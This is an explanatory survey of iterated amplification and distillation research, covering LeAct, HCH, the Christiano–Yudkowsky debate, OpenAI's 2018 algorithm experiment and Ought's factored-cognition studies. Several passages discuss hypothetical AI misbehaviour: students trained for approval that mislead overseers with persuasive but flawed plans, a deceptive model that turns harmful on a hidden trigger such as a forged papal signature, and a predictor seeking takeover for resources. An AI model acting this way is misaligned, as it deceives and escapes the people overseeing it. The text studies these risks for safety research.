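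### Finding reasons for an expert's moves

A poker solver, a program that calculates near-optimal play, can say how often to fold or call in any situation but not why. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, get the student to supply the reasons. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Show the student a situation and a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold", and have it write eight explanations of why that choice is best.
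2. Score each explanation by how much it helps the student predict the expert's choice.
3. Keep the two best explanations, provided they help at all.
4. Fine-tune the student to write the explanation and then the expert's exact choice, with only the situation in front of it.

The score is

score = log P(choice | situation, explanation) − log P(choice | situation)

If the student gives the expert's choice a 20% chance after its own reasoning and 60% after reading an explanation, the explanation's score is log 3, or about 1.1. An explanation that lowers the chance gets a negative score, and the software discards it.

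The filter matters because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any move. When Cai and his co-authors fine-tuned students on unfiltered explanations that the students had written for expert answers, they scored 12.5% on Countdown, compared with 40.7% for students trained on the answers alone. In one of the poker games, Yang and colleagues chose explanations at random instead of by score, and the student played worse.

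The student in every experiment was Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared LeAct with two other kinds of training. In one, the student copied the solver's choices without explanations. In the other, called expert iteration, the student reasoned without seeing the solver's choice and trained on the attempts that came closest to that choice. Before LeAct or expert iteration, the student trained on explanations by a leading language model, so the solver wasn't its only teacher.

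Flop Hold'em, the largest game, has about a billion possible situations. The students trained on 80,000 of them and were tested on 20,000 others. Their score was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the solver's and is 0 if they are identical. If the solver folds 70% of the time and the student 50%, the divergence is a little under 0.1. LeAct scored 0.0019, expert iteration 0.0053 and plain copying 0.0145. Most situations in the game have an obvious best move, which keeps all these numbers low. In 50,000 hands against each of the other two students, the LeAct student won an average of about 0.06 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand.

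A smaller game tested whether the students had learned principles or memorised cases. They trained on hands with the cards 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then played with 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. LeAct's distance from the solver was 0.72, and the other two were above 2. But 0.72 is still far worse than the 0.04 LeAct reached with the cards it had trained on, so most of its skill didn't carry over.

### A student that did better than its demonstrators

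In a second set of LeAct experiments, the student controlled a simulated robot that stacks cubes, and leading language models supplied the demonstrations instead of a solver. The models fully solved 26 of the 46 tasks in at least one attempt, and Yang and colleagues used the successful runs for training. They had no successful runs for the other 20 tasks.

On those 20 tasks, the LeAct student put 58% of the cubes in the right place. The models that supplied the demonstrations averaged 49%, counting the best of three attempts. No other student in these experiments scored higher than its source. A student that copied the demonstrations scored 40%, and LeAct's starting model, which had already learned from a leading language model's explanations, scored 48%.

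The comparison favours the student, because the researchers picked the 20 tasks on which its source had failed. If some of those failures were bad luck, the source would do better on a second try. The score also counts cubes rather than finished structures. On the 26 tasks with demonstrations, LeAct's student made less progress in a single attempt than students trained in other ways, and did better only when each student was scored on its best of 64 attempts. A fairer test would let the source models retry the same 20 tasks with as many attempts as the student had.

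## Iterated amplification and the dispute over it

The methods for getting more from expert solutions all need an expert who has already solved the hard problem. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification for problems that nobody has solved or has time to solve. The overseer answers each hard question with help from several copies of the current student. The question and its answer become a demonstration for the next student, whose copies then help the overseer answer harder questions.

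Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* (2016) gives an example. Suppose the student can't say whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. The overseer asks it how people measure solubility, and it replies that they see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. From two more questions, the overseer learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. The overseer had to know how to break up the question, but didn't need to know any of the facts. If the next student learns to make such comparisons in one step, the overseer can use them as single steps in longer problems.

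The whole loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
student = model with random weights
repeat:
    team = Amplify(person, student)
    student = Distill(team)
```

The amplify step gives the person as many calls to the student as they want, and tools such as written notes. The distill step trains a fast model to do what the person and copies of the student do together. At first the student's answers are useless, so the person answers easy questions alone and the student learns to imitate those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. In practice the amplify and distill steps would overlap. In comments included in Chi's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano says the process should take exactly as long as training a model normally does.

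Suppose the person consults two copies in every round, and each student imitates its team perfectly. The first student does the work of one person, the second the work of three, and the nth the work of 2ⁿ − 1. The tenth does the work of 1,023 people and the twentieth the work of more than a million, although the developer never has to assemble such a team. With unlimited data, training and model size, the student would become what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an endless tree of people who pass questions down and answers back up.

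Nothing outside the team checks the answers. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, improved in a similar loop, but the rules of the game determined the winner. In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues explain, the goal is present only in how the person combines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask copies of the student about the usefulness, costs and risks of each. One copy might estimate construction costs by asking others to find comparable projects. Somebody must still decide how much disruption a shorter journey is worth, and the student has to learn such value judgments along with the facts.

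### From easy tasks to hard ones

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give a more formal version. They arrange tasks in classes of increasing difficulty, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on up to a last class T_N. People supply two kinds of example:

- answers to the easiest tasks, those in T₀;
- examples of how to split a task in Tₙ into a finite number of slightly easier tasks in Tₙ₋₁, and how to combine the answers.

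A model M learns to copy both. Training then repeats two steps, starting with n = 1:

1. **Amplification.** M splits each task in Tₙ, answers each piece in a single call, and combines the answers.
2. **Distillation.** M trains on the resulting answers until it can do tasks in Tₙ in a single call.

The procedure is a recursive algorithm, with T₀ as the base case and splitting as the recursive step. In this version M does the splitting and combining in place of the overseer, so people don't have to take part in every answer. They also never supply a complete answer to anything harder than T₀.

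Distillation limits the computation needed in each round. If every task splits into two, a task in T₁₀ breaks down into 1,024 tasks in T₀. But if M can already do tasks in T₉ directly, the T₁₀ task needs only one split and two direct answers.

Easy-to-hard generalisation also starts with human answers to easy tasks, but relies on the student to generalise to harder ones unaided. In iterated amplification, the student learns how to get from one level to the next from human examples of splitting tasks into easier ones.

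### Multiplying 384 by 19

Evans and his co-authors illustrate the method with multiplication. They assume that the model can already add large numbers. People give it the products of single digits, show it how to multiply by 10, and provide examples of splitting, such as 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. It could then work out 384 × 19 as follows:

384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19

300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700

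84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596

The total is 7,296. Some of the pieces, such as 80 × 19, must be split further to reach products the model already knows. Once the model has learned to compute products like 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call, 384 × 19 takes only one split, and after another round it takes none. In principle, the model could learn 79,332 × 2,927 without working through the full tree of steps, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

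Evans and colleagues did not build this system, and they point out that it could easily fail. A small standard network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even if it trains on correct products of numbers below a million. Iterated amplification makes learning even harder, because the network trains on its own answers. A larger network might do better, but no model can compress every exponentially growing tree of steps into one call.

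However, the student doesn't need to follow the same steps as its team. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn shortcuts that deal with a problem as a whole. Programs for chess and Go also can't fit every line of play into one call, but they still play very well. Where distillation fails, Evans and his co-authors suggest going back to the slow process of splitting problems into pieces. The next round would then need more computation, since each piece would need its own team.

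Mistakes can also build up. Suppose each task splits into two, a wrong answer to either piece makes the whole answer wrong, and the model gets 0.1% of the easiest tasks wrong. If the mistakes are independent and each student copies them all, the share of wrong answers after ten rounds is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. Real students may do better, because the overseer can notice answers that contradict each other, and because strong students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues often avoided copying their teachers' mistakes.

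According to Chi, a round is useful only if amplification adds more to the student's ability than distillation loses. Christiano and colleagues emphasise that teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, and that ten copies that did only 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. But if distillation then lost 12% of the team's ability, the new student would be slightly worse than the old one.

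### Imitating the team or seeking its approval

Developers could distil the team's ability in two ways, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls imitative and approval-based amplification. In the first, the student learns to give the team's answers. In the second, the team scores the student's own answers, and the student learns from the scores by reinforcement learning.

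Approval may take the student further than imitation. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, a student trained on their scores can come up with ideas that nobody on the team would have had. Imitation can teach only what a tree of people could do, so the student won't learn to solve any problems that require insight that can't be split into steps. Hubinger also expects imitation to work better for tasks such as general decision-making than for fine motor control.

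Supporters of imitation prefer it because they know that perfect training would produce a student that behaves like HCH, in which every decision comes from a person the developer has chosen and instructed. When students are trained on approval instead, each learns to please a person who consults an earlier student trained the same way. Every level of the tree then contains models that have learned to win approval, and some may do so by misleading people.

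A student might, for example, propose a transit plan that sounds convincing but works badly. The developer will notice flaws that appear within a week and can correct the training. But if the flaws take ten years to appear, approval-based training will seem to work better than it does.

Hubinger mentions a possible remedy in which the person decides on an answer before seeing the student's, then scores the student's answer by how close it is to their own. Perfect training would then produce HCH again. But the person would still read the student's answer before scoring it, and a persuasive answer might change their mind about what counts as close.

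Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate people very poorly, and training would push against such behaviour.

Their argument fits the first round of iterated amplification best, because the student in that round imitates a person working alone. A later student may imitate the equivalent of a million people exchanging short messages, and there is no historical record of what such a group would do.

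Combining imitation with reward doesn't necessarily preserve the safety of imitation. Developers often train a language model for reward while penalising it for moving too far from a model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't reliably keep an advanced model's behaviour safe if the model it must stay close to only predicts trusted behaviour.

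Christiano told Chi that he preferred to distil by training the student for the overseer's approval rather than by imitation. The overseer is a person with AI help, who can understand far more of what the student does than a person alone. Christiano also thinks that judging each action, instead of waiting for its results, need not limit a student that is weaker than its overseer, because the overseer can consider long-term results when deciding what to approve. His case for approval therefore depends on the overseer staying ahead of the student, since an overseer that falls behind may no longer recognise a bad proposal.

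### Whether people can split any task

Both versions assume that people can split any task of interest into easier ones, which Evans and colleagues call a strong assumption. Its defenders think that a sufficiently capable person, with unlimited time, memory and equally capable assistants, could eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could. They claim only that some experts are capable enough, not that everyone is.

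Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often do much better than individuals, although organisations are harder to manage than copies of a model. The copies have no careers or rivalries, and can work one after another on tasks that a group of people couldn't do in parallel.

Christiano himself provides one of the hardest counterexamples. Suppose a team must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and none has ever encountered calculus. No single member may be able to understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly, which Christiano says "sounds like a hard problem."

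*Capability amplification* calls a barrier like this an obstruction. An obstruction divides possible systems into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a system from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the higher group. In Christiano's artificial example, a person has memorised a random yes-or-no answer for every string of ones and zeros, but can recall an answer only after hearing the whole string at one digit per second. If each session lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, nobody can extract the answer for a string of 100,000 digits. More copies of the person don't help, because none hears the string to the end.

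Learning what people value could be a real obstruction, since someone may need months of reflection to work out what they want. Christiano doesn't consider it serious, because a system with only a basic understanding of human values could still keep people in control and learn more about what they want later.

How much each person sees also affects what the team can do. If people read long and varied messages, one of them may read a manipulative argument and pass it on. Some versions of the proposal limit each person to very small pieces of text to prevent this. But people who see so little may have to follow fixed rules, like the parts of a computer, and the team may run a program that none of its members understands.

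### Whether a small set of human examples is enough

Even if people can split every task, the student has to learn how from a limited number of examples. One critic listed four requirements for training a student on human reasoning in this way:

1. A small set of expensive human examples must cover all the important kinds of reasoning that the overseer uses.
2. That reasoning must be enough to handle every future task, once the task has been split far enough.
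3. At each round, the student must know how to split a new task into pieces similar to those it has trained on.
4. The current student must predict what the next one will face well enough to create suitable training data for it. This is hard if other agents are deliberately trying to cause trouble.

Christiano saw no reason to separate the first two. He replied that the aim is to find training data that describe a "universal" core of behaviour, from which the student can work out the rest. The critic answered that the risks are separate, because human reasoning may not be universal, and even if it is, a data set may fail to capture it. This distinction seems right, since collecting more examples could fix the second problem but not the first.

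On the third requirement, Christiano thought the student doesn't need to know what it has trained on, only to have something that leads it back towards tasks on which the human examples are reliable, such as a preference for simpler questions. The critic wondered what would happen if the student had to do unfamiliar tasks to reach those. For example, a student that has learned to split legal questions might face a dispute over a chemical patent. It could reach simple questions about chemistry only by first splitting the dispute in a way no example had shown.

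Christiano's reply to the fourth requirement concerns deliberate harm rather than ordinary mistakes. A student that behaves well on its training questions but turns harmful on some other input must be able to distinguish that input from the training questions. The dangerous inputs are easy for the student to recognise but hard for a developer to produce. His example is a model that would kill everyone if it received an edict signed by the pope. The developer can't forge the signature, but might find the part of the model that checks it, set that part's output to "valid", and see what the model does. This would require tools for inspecting and changing a model's internal workings.

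### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, raised several objections to the proposal, and Christiano replied to most of them.

Yudkowsky's first objection is that a team of well-meaning members may not be well-meaning as a whole. Thousands of decent people could act as the parts of a computer, following rules and passing slips of paper, and run a harmful program without knowing it. Their decency would have no effect on what the program does. Similarly, if an amplified team understands something that none of its members does, the members can't tell whether the team is using that knowledge for harm.

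Yudkowsky gives the example of a group whose members each start with arithmetic and can learn algebra within a day. Together they must invent an advanced way to train neural networks that depends on calculus. He doesn't see how they could do this unless they were unknowingly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought a system becomes dangerous when something inside it searches hard for results that people don't want. He proposed starting with weak agents that don't do this, combining them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeating the process. He conceded that amplification would fail if the system couldn't become more capable without such a search. But he thought a team could do things that seemed to him even harder than Yudkowsky's example. He wanted to find simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky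 would predict different results.

Yudkowsky also objects that the team has no outside measure of success. A Go program can keep improving because wins and losses show which moves were good. Suppose a network plays slightly better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A developer could train a second network to reach the same conclusions faster, and a third to do the same for the second. None of them would get past that point, because they would have no wins or losses to learn from.

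Christiano accepts the comparison. He says amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He considers that good enough because he expects people to reach adequate answers eventually, even if each works for only a short time. The disagreement on this point is again about whether short pieces of work can add up to a long one.

Another objection is that an imperfect imitation of a trustworthy person might have flaws that people can't notice. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of the person wouldn't do such extra things. Yudkowsky would also trust an imitation that was known to be the same person but slightly less intelligent. He would not trust one that people merely couldn't tell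 from the original.

He also thinks that exactly imitating a person takes more ability than that person has. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that could imitate people exactly might therefore already be dangerous, and the developer would need some other way to control it before iterated amplification could begin.

Christiano doesn't rely on exact imitation either. He wants a team more capable than the student to inspect the student's internal workings and judge whether an action has hidden harmful effects. The developer would also search for situations where the student might behave badly. An imperfect student could then make many mistakes without pursuing harmful goals. He considers both forms of inspection hard, and says he would lose most of his hope for the approach if either proved impossible.

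Cohen and Hutter answer a related argument that Yudkowsky made in 2008. He claimed that predicting people very accurately may require a model to have a part that chooses what to think about, and that this part might try to take over the world to get more resources for its predictions. They reply that, in its experience, this part's choices have affected only the calculation of the next prediction. The simplest explanation is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to plan a takeover. This reply assumes that the model prefers simple explanations. It is also weaker for a student whose earlier answers visibly changed the world, because those changes would be evidence that its choices matter outside the computer.

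Cost was a further problem. To guard against deceptive students, Christiano had considered training a million varied predictors and checking them against a real person whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. If a day is eight hours, the labour would cost about $12.4 billion at Mercor's average rate.

Christiano expected that better mathematics could reduce this to a few samples for each bad predictor. He agreed that a method that made AI a million times slower could not succeed, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. By then he had largely given up on using so many predictors, and thought that verifying a model's behaviour and inspecting its internal workings were more promising.

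### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Researchers can test whether people can split up hard tasks before training any model, because people can also play the student. *Capability amplification* suggests finding out what many people, each with an hour to think, can do together. Christiano was most interested in ideas slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand in an hour. OpenAI and Ought, a non-profit where Stuhlmüller worked, later ran experiments with people.

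Such a test can show that people can split a particular task, but it is harder to prove that they can't, because a failed attempt may mean only that nobody found the right way to do it. Still, if well-trained teams repeatedly failed at problems that one expert could solve in a week, that would be strong evidence against the proposal.

Measuring what distillation loses is easier. On problems with known answers, researchers can hide the answers during training and use them only to compare the team with the student after each round. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2018 on algorithm tasks, but they used a program to split the tasks.

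Researchers could find out how many human examples are enough by training one model on many kinds of splitting and testing it on problems unlike those in its training data. Evans and colleagues propose such a project on high-school mathematics. They doubt that the ways people usually solve problems are the best examples of splitting, so experts might need training to supply good ones.

Researchers could also compare imitation with approval by using the same team to train one student each way. They could then ask both students questions whose answers experts can check later, and count how often each gives a persuasive wrong answer. The result wouldn't cover plans whose faults take ten years to appear.

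The dispute over the student's intentions is the hardest to settle by testing. Tests may catch a student behaving badly, but a student that passes every test may still behave badly when it sees a trigger that no tester can produce, such as the pope's signature.

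## The 2018 test of iterated amplification on algorithm problems

The first experiment on iterated amplification tested whether a model that learns from answers it helped produce would improve steadily or accumulate mistakes until its answers were useless. Christiano and colleagues picked five puzzles that a short program can split into smaller ones and used that program as the overseer, so the experiment did not test whether people can split hard tasks.

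Computers can solve all five puzzles directly, using methods that OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says "we pretend we don't know". The researchers hid the correct answers from the student and used them only to grade its work. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the correct answers with ordinary supervised learning. They hoped the amplified student would do about as well as this copy with far less information, and didn't expect it to do better.

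### Five puzzles

Each puzzle consists of a set of facts and questions about them. The table describes the puzzles at their largest size.

| Puzzle | Facts | Question | How the program splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ, which rearranges 64 items | Where does item x end up after k applications of σ? | Apply σ half as many times, twice over, and once more if k is odd |
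| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and a table of f | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
| Wildcard search | A table giving −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits | What is the total for all strings that match `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals |
| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label |
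| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How many links lead from x to y? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far it is from y, and add one |

The program can also ask "primitive" questions, such as where σ sends a single item. The software answers these correctly without using the student.

Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 to 3. To find σ⁵(1), where item 1 ends up after five applications, the program takes three steps:

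1. It asks the student for σ²(1), and the student answers 7.
2. It asks the student for σ²(7), and the student answers 8.
3. It looks up σ(8), which is 3.

The student then trains to give the answer 3 in one call. Once it can do fifth powers reliably, the program can find a tenth power with two questions. The process can start because the program can compute squares and cubes itself with only two or three lookups.

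Shortest path decomposes less neatly, because one of its questions has itself as a subquestion. To find the first point on the route from x to y, the program queries the student with that same question. It gets a second candidate either by repeating the query or by picking a random neighbour of x. If only one candidate is a neighbour of x, the program returns it. If both are, it queries the student for distances and returns the closer one. If neither is, it returns a random neighbour. The student can therefore learn to name neighbours first, and later to name good ones as its distance estimates improve.

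### The model that imitates the overseer

The paper calls the student X and the overseer H. To spare the overseer from splitting millions of questions, the researchers trained a second model, H′, to imitate the overseer's part of the work. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The overseer program answered a sample of questions with the student's help, and the software recorded each subquestion, each reply and the final answer.
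2. H′ trained on these records to predict what the program would ask next and what it would finally answer.
3. H′ took the program's place and answered many more questions with the student's help.
4. The student trained to give the answers from the third process in a single call.

H′ had to keep training throughout, because the student's replies kept changing. When the replies contradicted each other or were not enough to determine an answer, the program answered "?", and H′ had to learn to do the same.

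H′ received only the questions and replies, not the full set of facts. Splitting σ⁵(1) requires no information about σ. The researchers also wrote the exponents in binary, in which 5 is 101. Dropping the last digit leaves 10, which is 2 in binary, and the dropped 1 means the answer needs one extra application of σ. H′ could copy symbols from earlier questions and replies, so for this puzzle it had to learn little more than how to drop a digit and copy the rest.

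### Thousands of calls instead of millions of answers

The amplified student learned all five puzzles, and at worst took modestly more training steps than the student trained on correct answers. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both the student and H′, and training used each answer about ten times. The researchers produced the answers on a separate machine, so training took no longer overall.

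Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The amplified student needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer program, depending on the puzzle. If a person handled each call in one minute, the work would take the following time:

| Puzzle | Calls to the overseer | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 | 100 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 | 117 |
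| Wildcard search | 10,000 | 167 |
| Union find | 20,000 | 333 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 | 400 |

At the same speed of one per minute, ten million complete answers would take about 167,000 hours. At Mercor's average rate, the calls would cost $11,000 to $44,000 and the complete answers $18.5 million. A person would probably need more than a minute to work out σ⁶³(x), so the complete answers would cost even more than this.

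Amplification saved only the overseer's time, as the student didn't learn from fewer examples. By the end of training on the smaller puzzles, each batch held 50 sets of facts with 64 questions about each, so 100,000 batches of that size would contain 320 million questions. Each answer was used about ten times, which makes up to 32 million different demonstrations, all produced by H′ and the student.

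Christiano and colleagues expect a similar saving on realistic tasks, because splitting a task with the student's help can't be harder than doing the whole task without it. They also expect realistic tasks to need far more calls, since H′ might have to be a good language model before it could imitate a person. The figures in the table support this, as union find and shortest path have the most complicated splitting rules of the five and needed the most calls.

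### How errors could grow from level to level

In permutation powering, every question above a cube depends on two replies from the student. Suppose that the student also fails to reproduce 1% of its team's answers at each level. If eₙ is the student's error rate at level n, the team's error at the next level is at most 2eₙ, because a wrong answer requires at least one wrong reply. Distillation then adds 1%:

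eₙ₊₁ ≤ 2eₙ + 1%

The team makes no mistakes at the first level because it relies only on lookups, so e₁ is 1%. Working up from there gives eₙ ≤ (2ⁿ − 1) × 1%.

| Power of σ | Team's error, at most | Student's error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0% | 1% |
| 4–7 | 2% | 3% |
| 8–15 | 6% | 7% |
| 16–31 | 14% | 15% |
| 32–63 | 30% | 31% |

This is a worst case, but it is close to what one would expect for permutations. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so if the first reply is wrong and the second step is right, the final answer must be wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the student's error at the top level is still about 28%.

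The training curves for permutation powering show the predicted pattern. The student was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was less accurate at each level than the student one level below. But Christiano and colleagues describe this second gap as slight, and the student's final accuracy was close to that of a student trained on correct answers. There was no sign of a 31% error on the highest powers, which would have been easy to see.

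The most likely explanation is that distillation error fell below 1%. The same rule gives the right answer for every permutation, so a network that trains on tens of millions of examples can learn it almost exactly. If distillation adds only 0.1% at each level, the error bound at the top level falls to 3.1%. All the levels also trained together, so the team got better at high powers as the student got better at low ones. The software replaced old answers with new ones after about ten uses, so mistakes from early in training didn't stay in the data.

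As another precaution, when the team consulted the student, the software used an average of the student's weights over about 1,000 batches instead of the latest weights. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. In the shortest path puzzle, the program could also catch some mistakes, for example by checking that the suggested first point was a neighbour. Permutation powering has no such check, so the student had to be accurate. The paper reports no experiment that separates these effects.

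Language models may not be so accurate. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) found that the error of small fine-tuned models, such as Qwen-1.5B and Gemma-2B, could grow faster than linearly with the number of reasoning steps. In its analysis, each later step multiplies an earlier error by a factor that depends on how sensitive the step is to its input. The paper proposes training models to be less sensitive.

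Splitting a task into separate calls may limit this damage. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a call returns only its answer, mistakes in its working can't mislead the other calls, whereas in one long reasoning trace they remain in the context for later steps. The calls in the 2018 experiment also returned only answers. A wrong answer still does harm whether or not the task is split.

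### Starting with small puzzles

The student trained on a curriculum that started with puzzles of size 8. Whenever the student matched at least 85% of its team's answers, not counting "?" answers, the software raised the maximum size, up to 64. Half of the training puzzles were at the current maximum, and most of the rest were smaller. Accuracy on the largest puzzles dropped after each increase and then recovered.

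Agreement with the team shows that the student is learning what the team teaches, but the team may still be wrong. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use the same rule on a task whose answers nobody can grade.

Supervised learning also needed a curriculum to learn the puzzles in a reasonable time, so the need wasn't specific to amplification. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, help explain why a curriculum matters. They studied a related puzzle in which a model must apply k permutations listed in the question, alternating with k hidden ones that it has to learn. They prove that if all the examples have the full length, a broad class of learning methods, used as a model of how neural networks train, needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation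 that grows exponentially with k.

Adding examples of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on removes the exponential growth. A transformer, the type of network used for both the 2018 student and modern language models, can then learn one doubling in each layer by joining two stretches it has already learned to follow. In this construction, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough, which is seven for k = 64. Training can begin with the short examples or mix all the lengths from the start.

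The 2018 permutation powering task used such a mixture. The software chose equally often from the five ranges of powers in the error table, so that the student would practise every subquestion its team might ask. Amplification therefore produces roughly the kind of data the theorem requires. The match isn't exact, because the proof of exponential difficulty relies on hidden permutations, which the 2018 puzzle doesn't have, and because Wang and colleagues assume that all the training answers are correct.

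### An overseer that makes mistakes

The overseer program in the 2018 experiment never split a question wrongly, but a person sometimes would. Richard Möhn and William Saunders adapted the original code so that others could run it, and Möhn added a way to make the overseer fail. He wanted to know whether iterated amplification would need a separate step to keep failures from multiplying.

One such step is for the overseer to put each subquestion to three copies of the student and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong 0.03% of the time. Two subquestions then add about 0.06% to the 1% lost in distillation, so the student's error stays below 1.1% at every level instead of climbing to 31%. Voting triples the number of calls, and it fails if the copies make the same mistakes, which identical copies tend to do when asked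 an identical question. The overseer could get more independent answers by reaching σ⁵(x) in different ways, for example through σ⁴(x) as well as σ²(x).

Möhn's first results suggest that such a vote may not always be necessary. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he reports that the student became more reliable than the faulty team it learned from. (SupAmp is his name for the 2018 system.) In the original experiment, the student was always slightly worse than its team.

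Random mistakes would explain the difference. Suppose the team gives a random wrong item in 10% of its answers to permutation questions. With 64 items, the right one appears 90% of the time and each wrong one about 0.16% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and picks the most likely item is always right. Its next team then starts from correct answers, so the mistakes don't build up.

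A consistent mistake would have the opposite effect. If the overseer always forgot the extra application of σ when k is odd, the student would learn the wrong rule for every odd power, and a vote between copies wouldn't correct it. People who split tasks probably make both kinds of mistake. An example of a consistent one is leaving maintenance out of every cost estimate for a bridge because you don't know that bridges need it.

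Möhn's evidence is limited. He used a very small model on easy versions of the puzzles, and says his other results either confirmed what he already understood or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. He had planned to try a version with reinforcement learning next, but left AI safety research in 2020.

His runs at least show that someone else can get the method to work. With the adapted code, a small model reaches close to 100% accuracy on permutation powering after about 4,000 training steps, which takes around 25 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. As late as July 2019, Evans and colleagues described the 2018 paper as the only one that had implemented iterated amplification.

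### What real tasks would add

The experiment provides no evidence about whether people can split interesting tasks into smaller ones, as its authors say. According to OpenAI, using people would have introduced complications, and the researchers planned to do it later. The program used instead had a correct way to split every question before training began, while someone designing a transit system has to work out what to ask.

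The puzzles were also unusually uniform. Evans and colleagues point out that the researchers trained a new model for each one, and that every puzzle splits into smaller versions of itself. The researchers could therefore start with a set of questions that already included every subquestion. While a shortest path question leads only to other questions about paths and links, a question about a transit system leads to questions about geology, wages and public opinion. One model would have to answer them all, and somebody would have to choose training questions that cover these subjects in advance.

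Even the largest puzzles were small enough to solve by splitting alone. Finding σ⁶³(x) takes 63 lookups, and a wildcard question with six stars takes 64. The student learned to compress this work into one call, but a person could have done it by hand. The case for iterated amplification rests on trees of questions far too large for anyone to work through.

The 2018 researchers could also compare the student's work with correct answers, which nobody would have for a transit plan.

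## People splitting tasks: Ought's experiments and OpenAI's book summaries

The 2018 experiment left open whether people can split real tasks. The non-profit Ought tested this in its "factored cognition" experiments, which used people in place of the student's copies. Many people each worked briefly on one piece of a problem without seeing the rest.

### Working in ten-minute turns

At first Ought mostly built software. Its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reported only informal experiments with one user at a time. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) described two web apps for larger groups, Mosaic and Relay. In Mosaic, participants answered a question by asking subquestions, which others answered in the same way. Relay imposed no such structure, so Ought could see how people chose to divide the work. Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, said that the early experiments were small and that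 the participants already knew the theory behind amplification.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which people solved mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, each continuing where the last had stopped. Some parts of the problems were well suited to a single turn. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a participant could program in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem.

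Reading a predecessor's notes also takes time. Suppose a problem needs an hour of new work, and each person has ten minutes but spends four of them reading notes. The problem then needs ten people instead of six. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, progress stops. One participant said the experience had changed how they documented their own projects, so that they could resume them faster.

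A failed relay is weak evidence against splitting tasks, because defenders of the approach never expected a small group to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook. They thought this would take far larger trees of questions, with software reusing old answers or doing some of the splitting. But if only enormous teams can succeed, experiments with people can hardly test the idea.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

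In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the task of producing work to splitting up the task of evaluating it. By October, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total on the experiments. Judges could read only 650 characters, about 110 words. Ought also tried to automate the splitting with the language models of the time, which reached 30% accuracy on a set of questions that each combine several simpler ones.

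A later experiment used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether the step was valid. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* reports that this exposed some false claims, because their arguments contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

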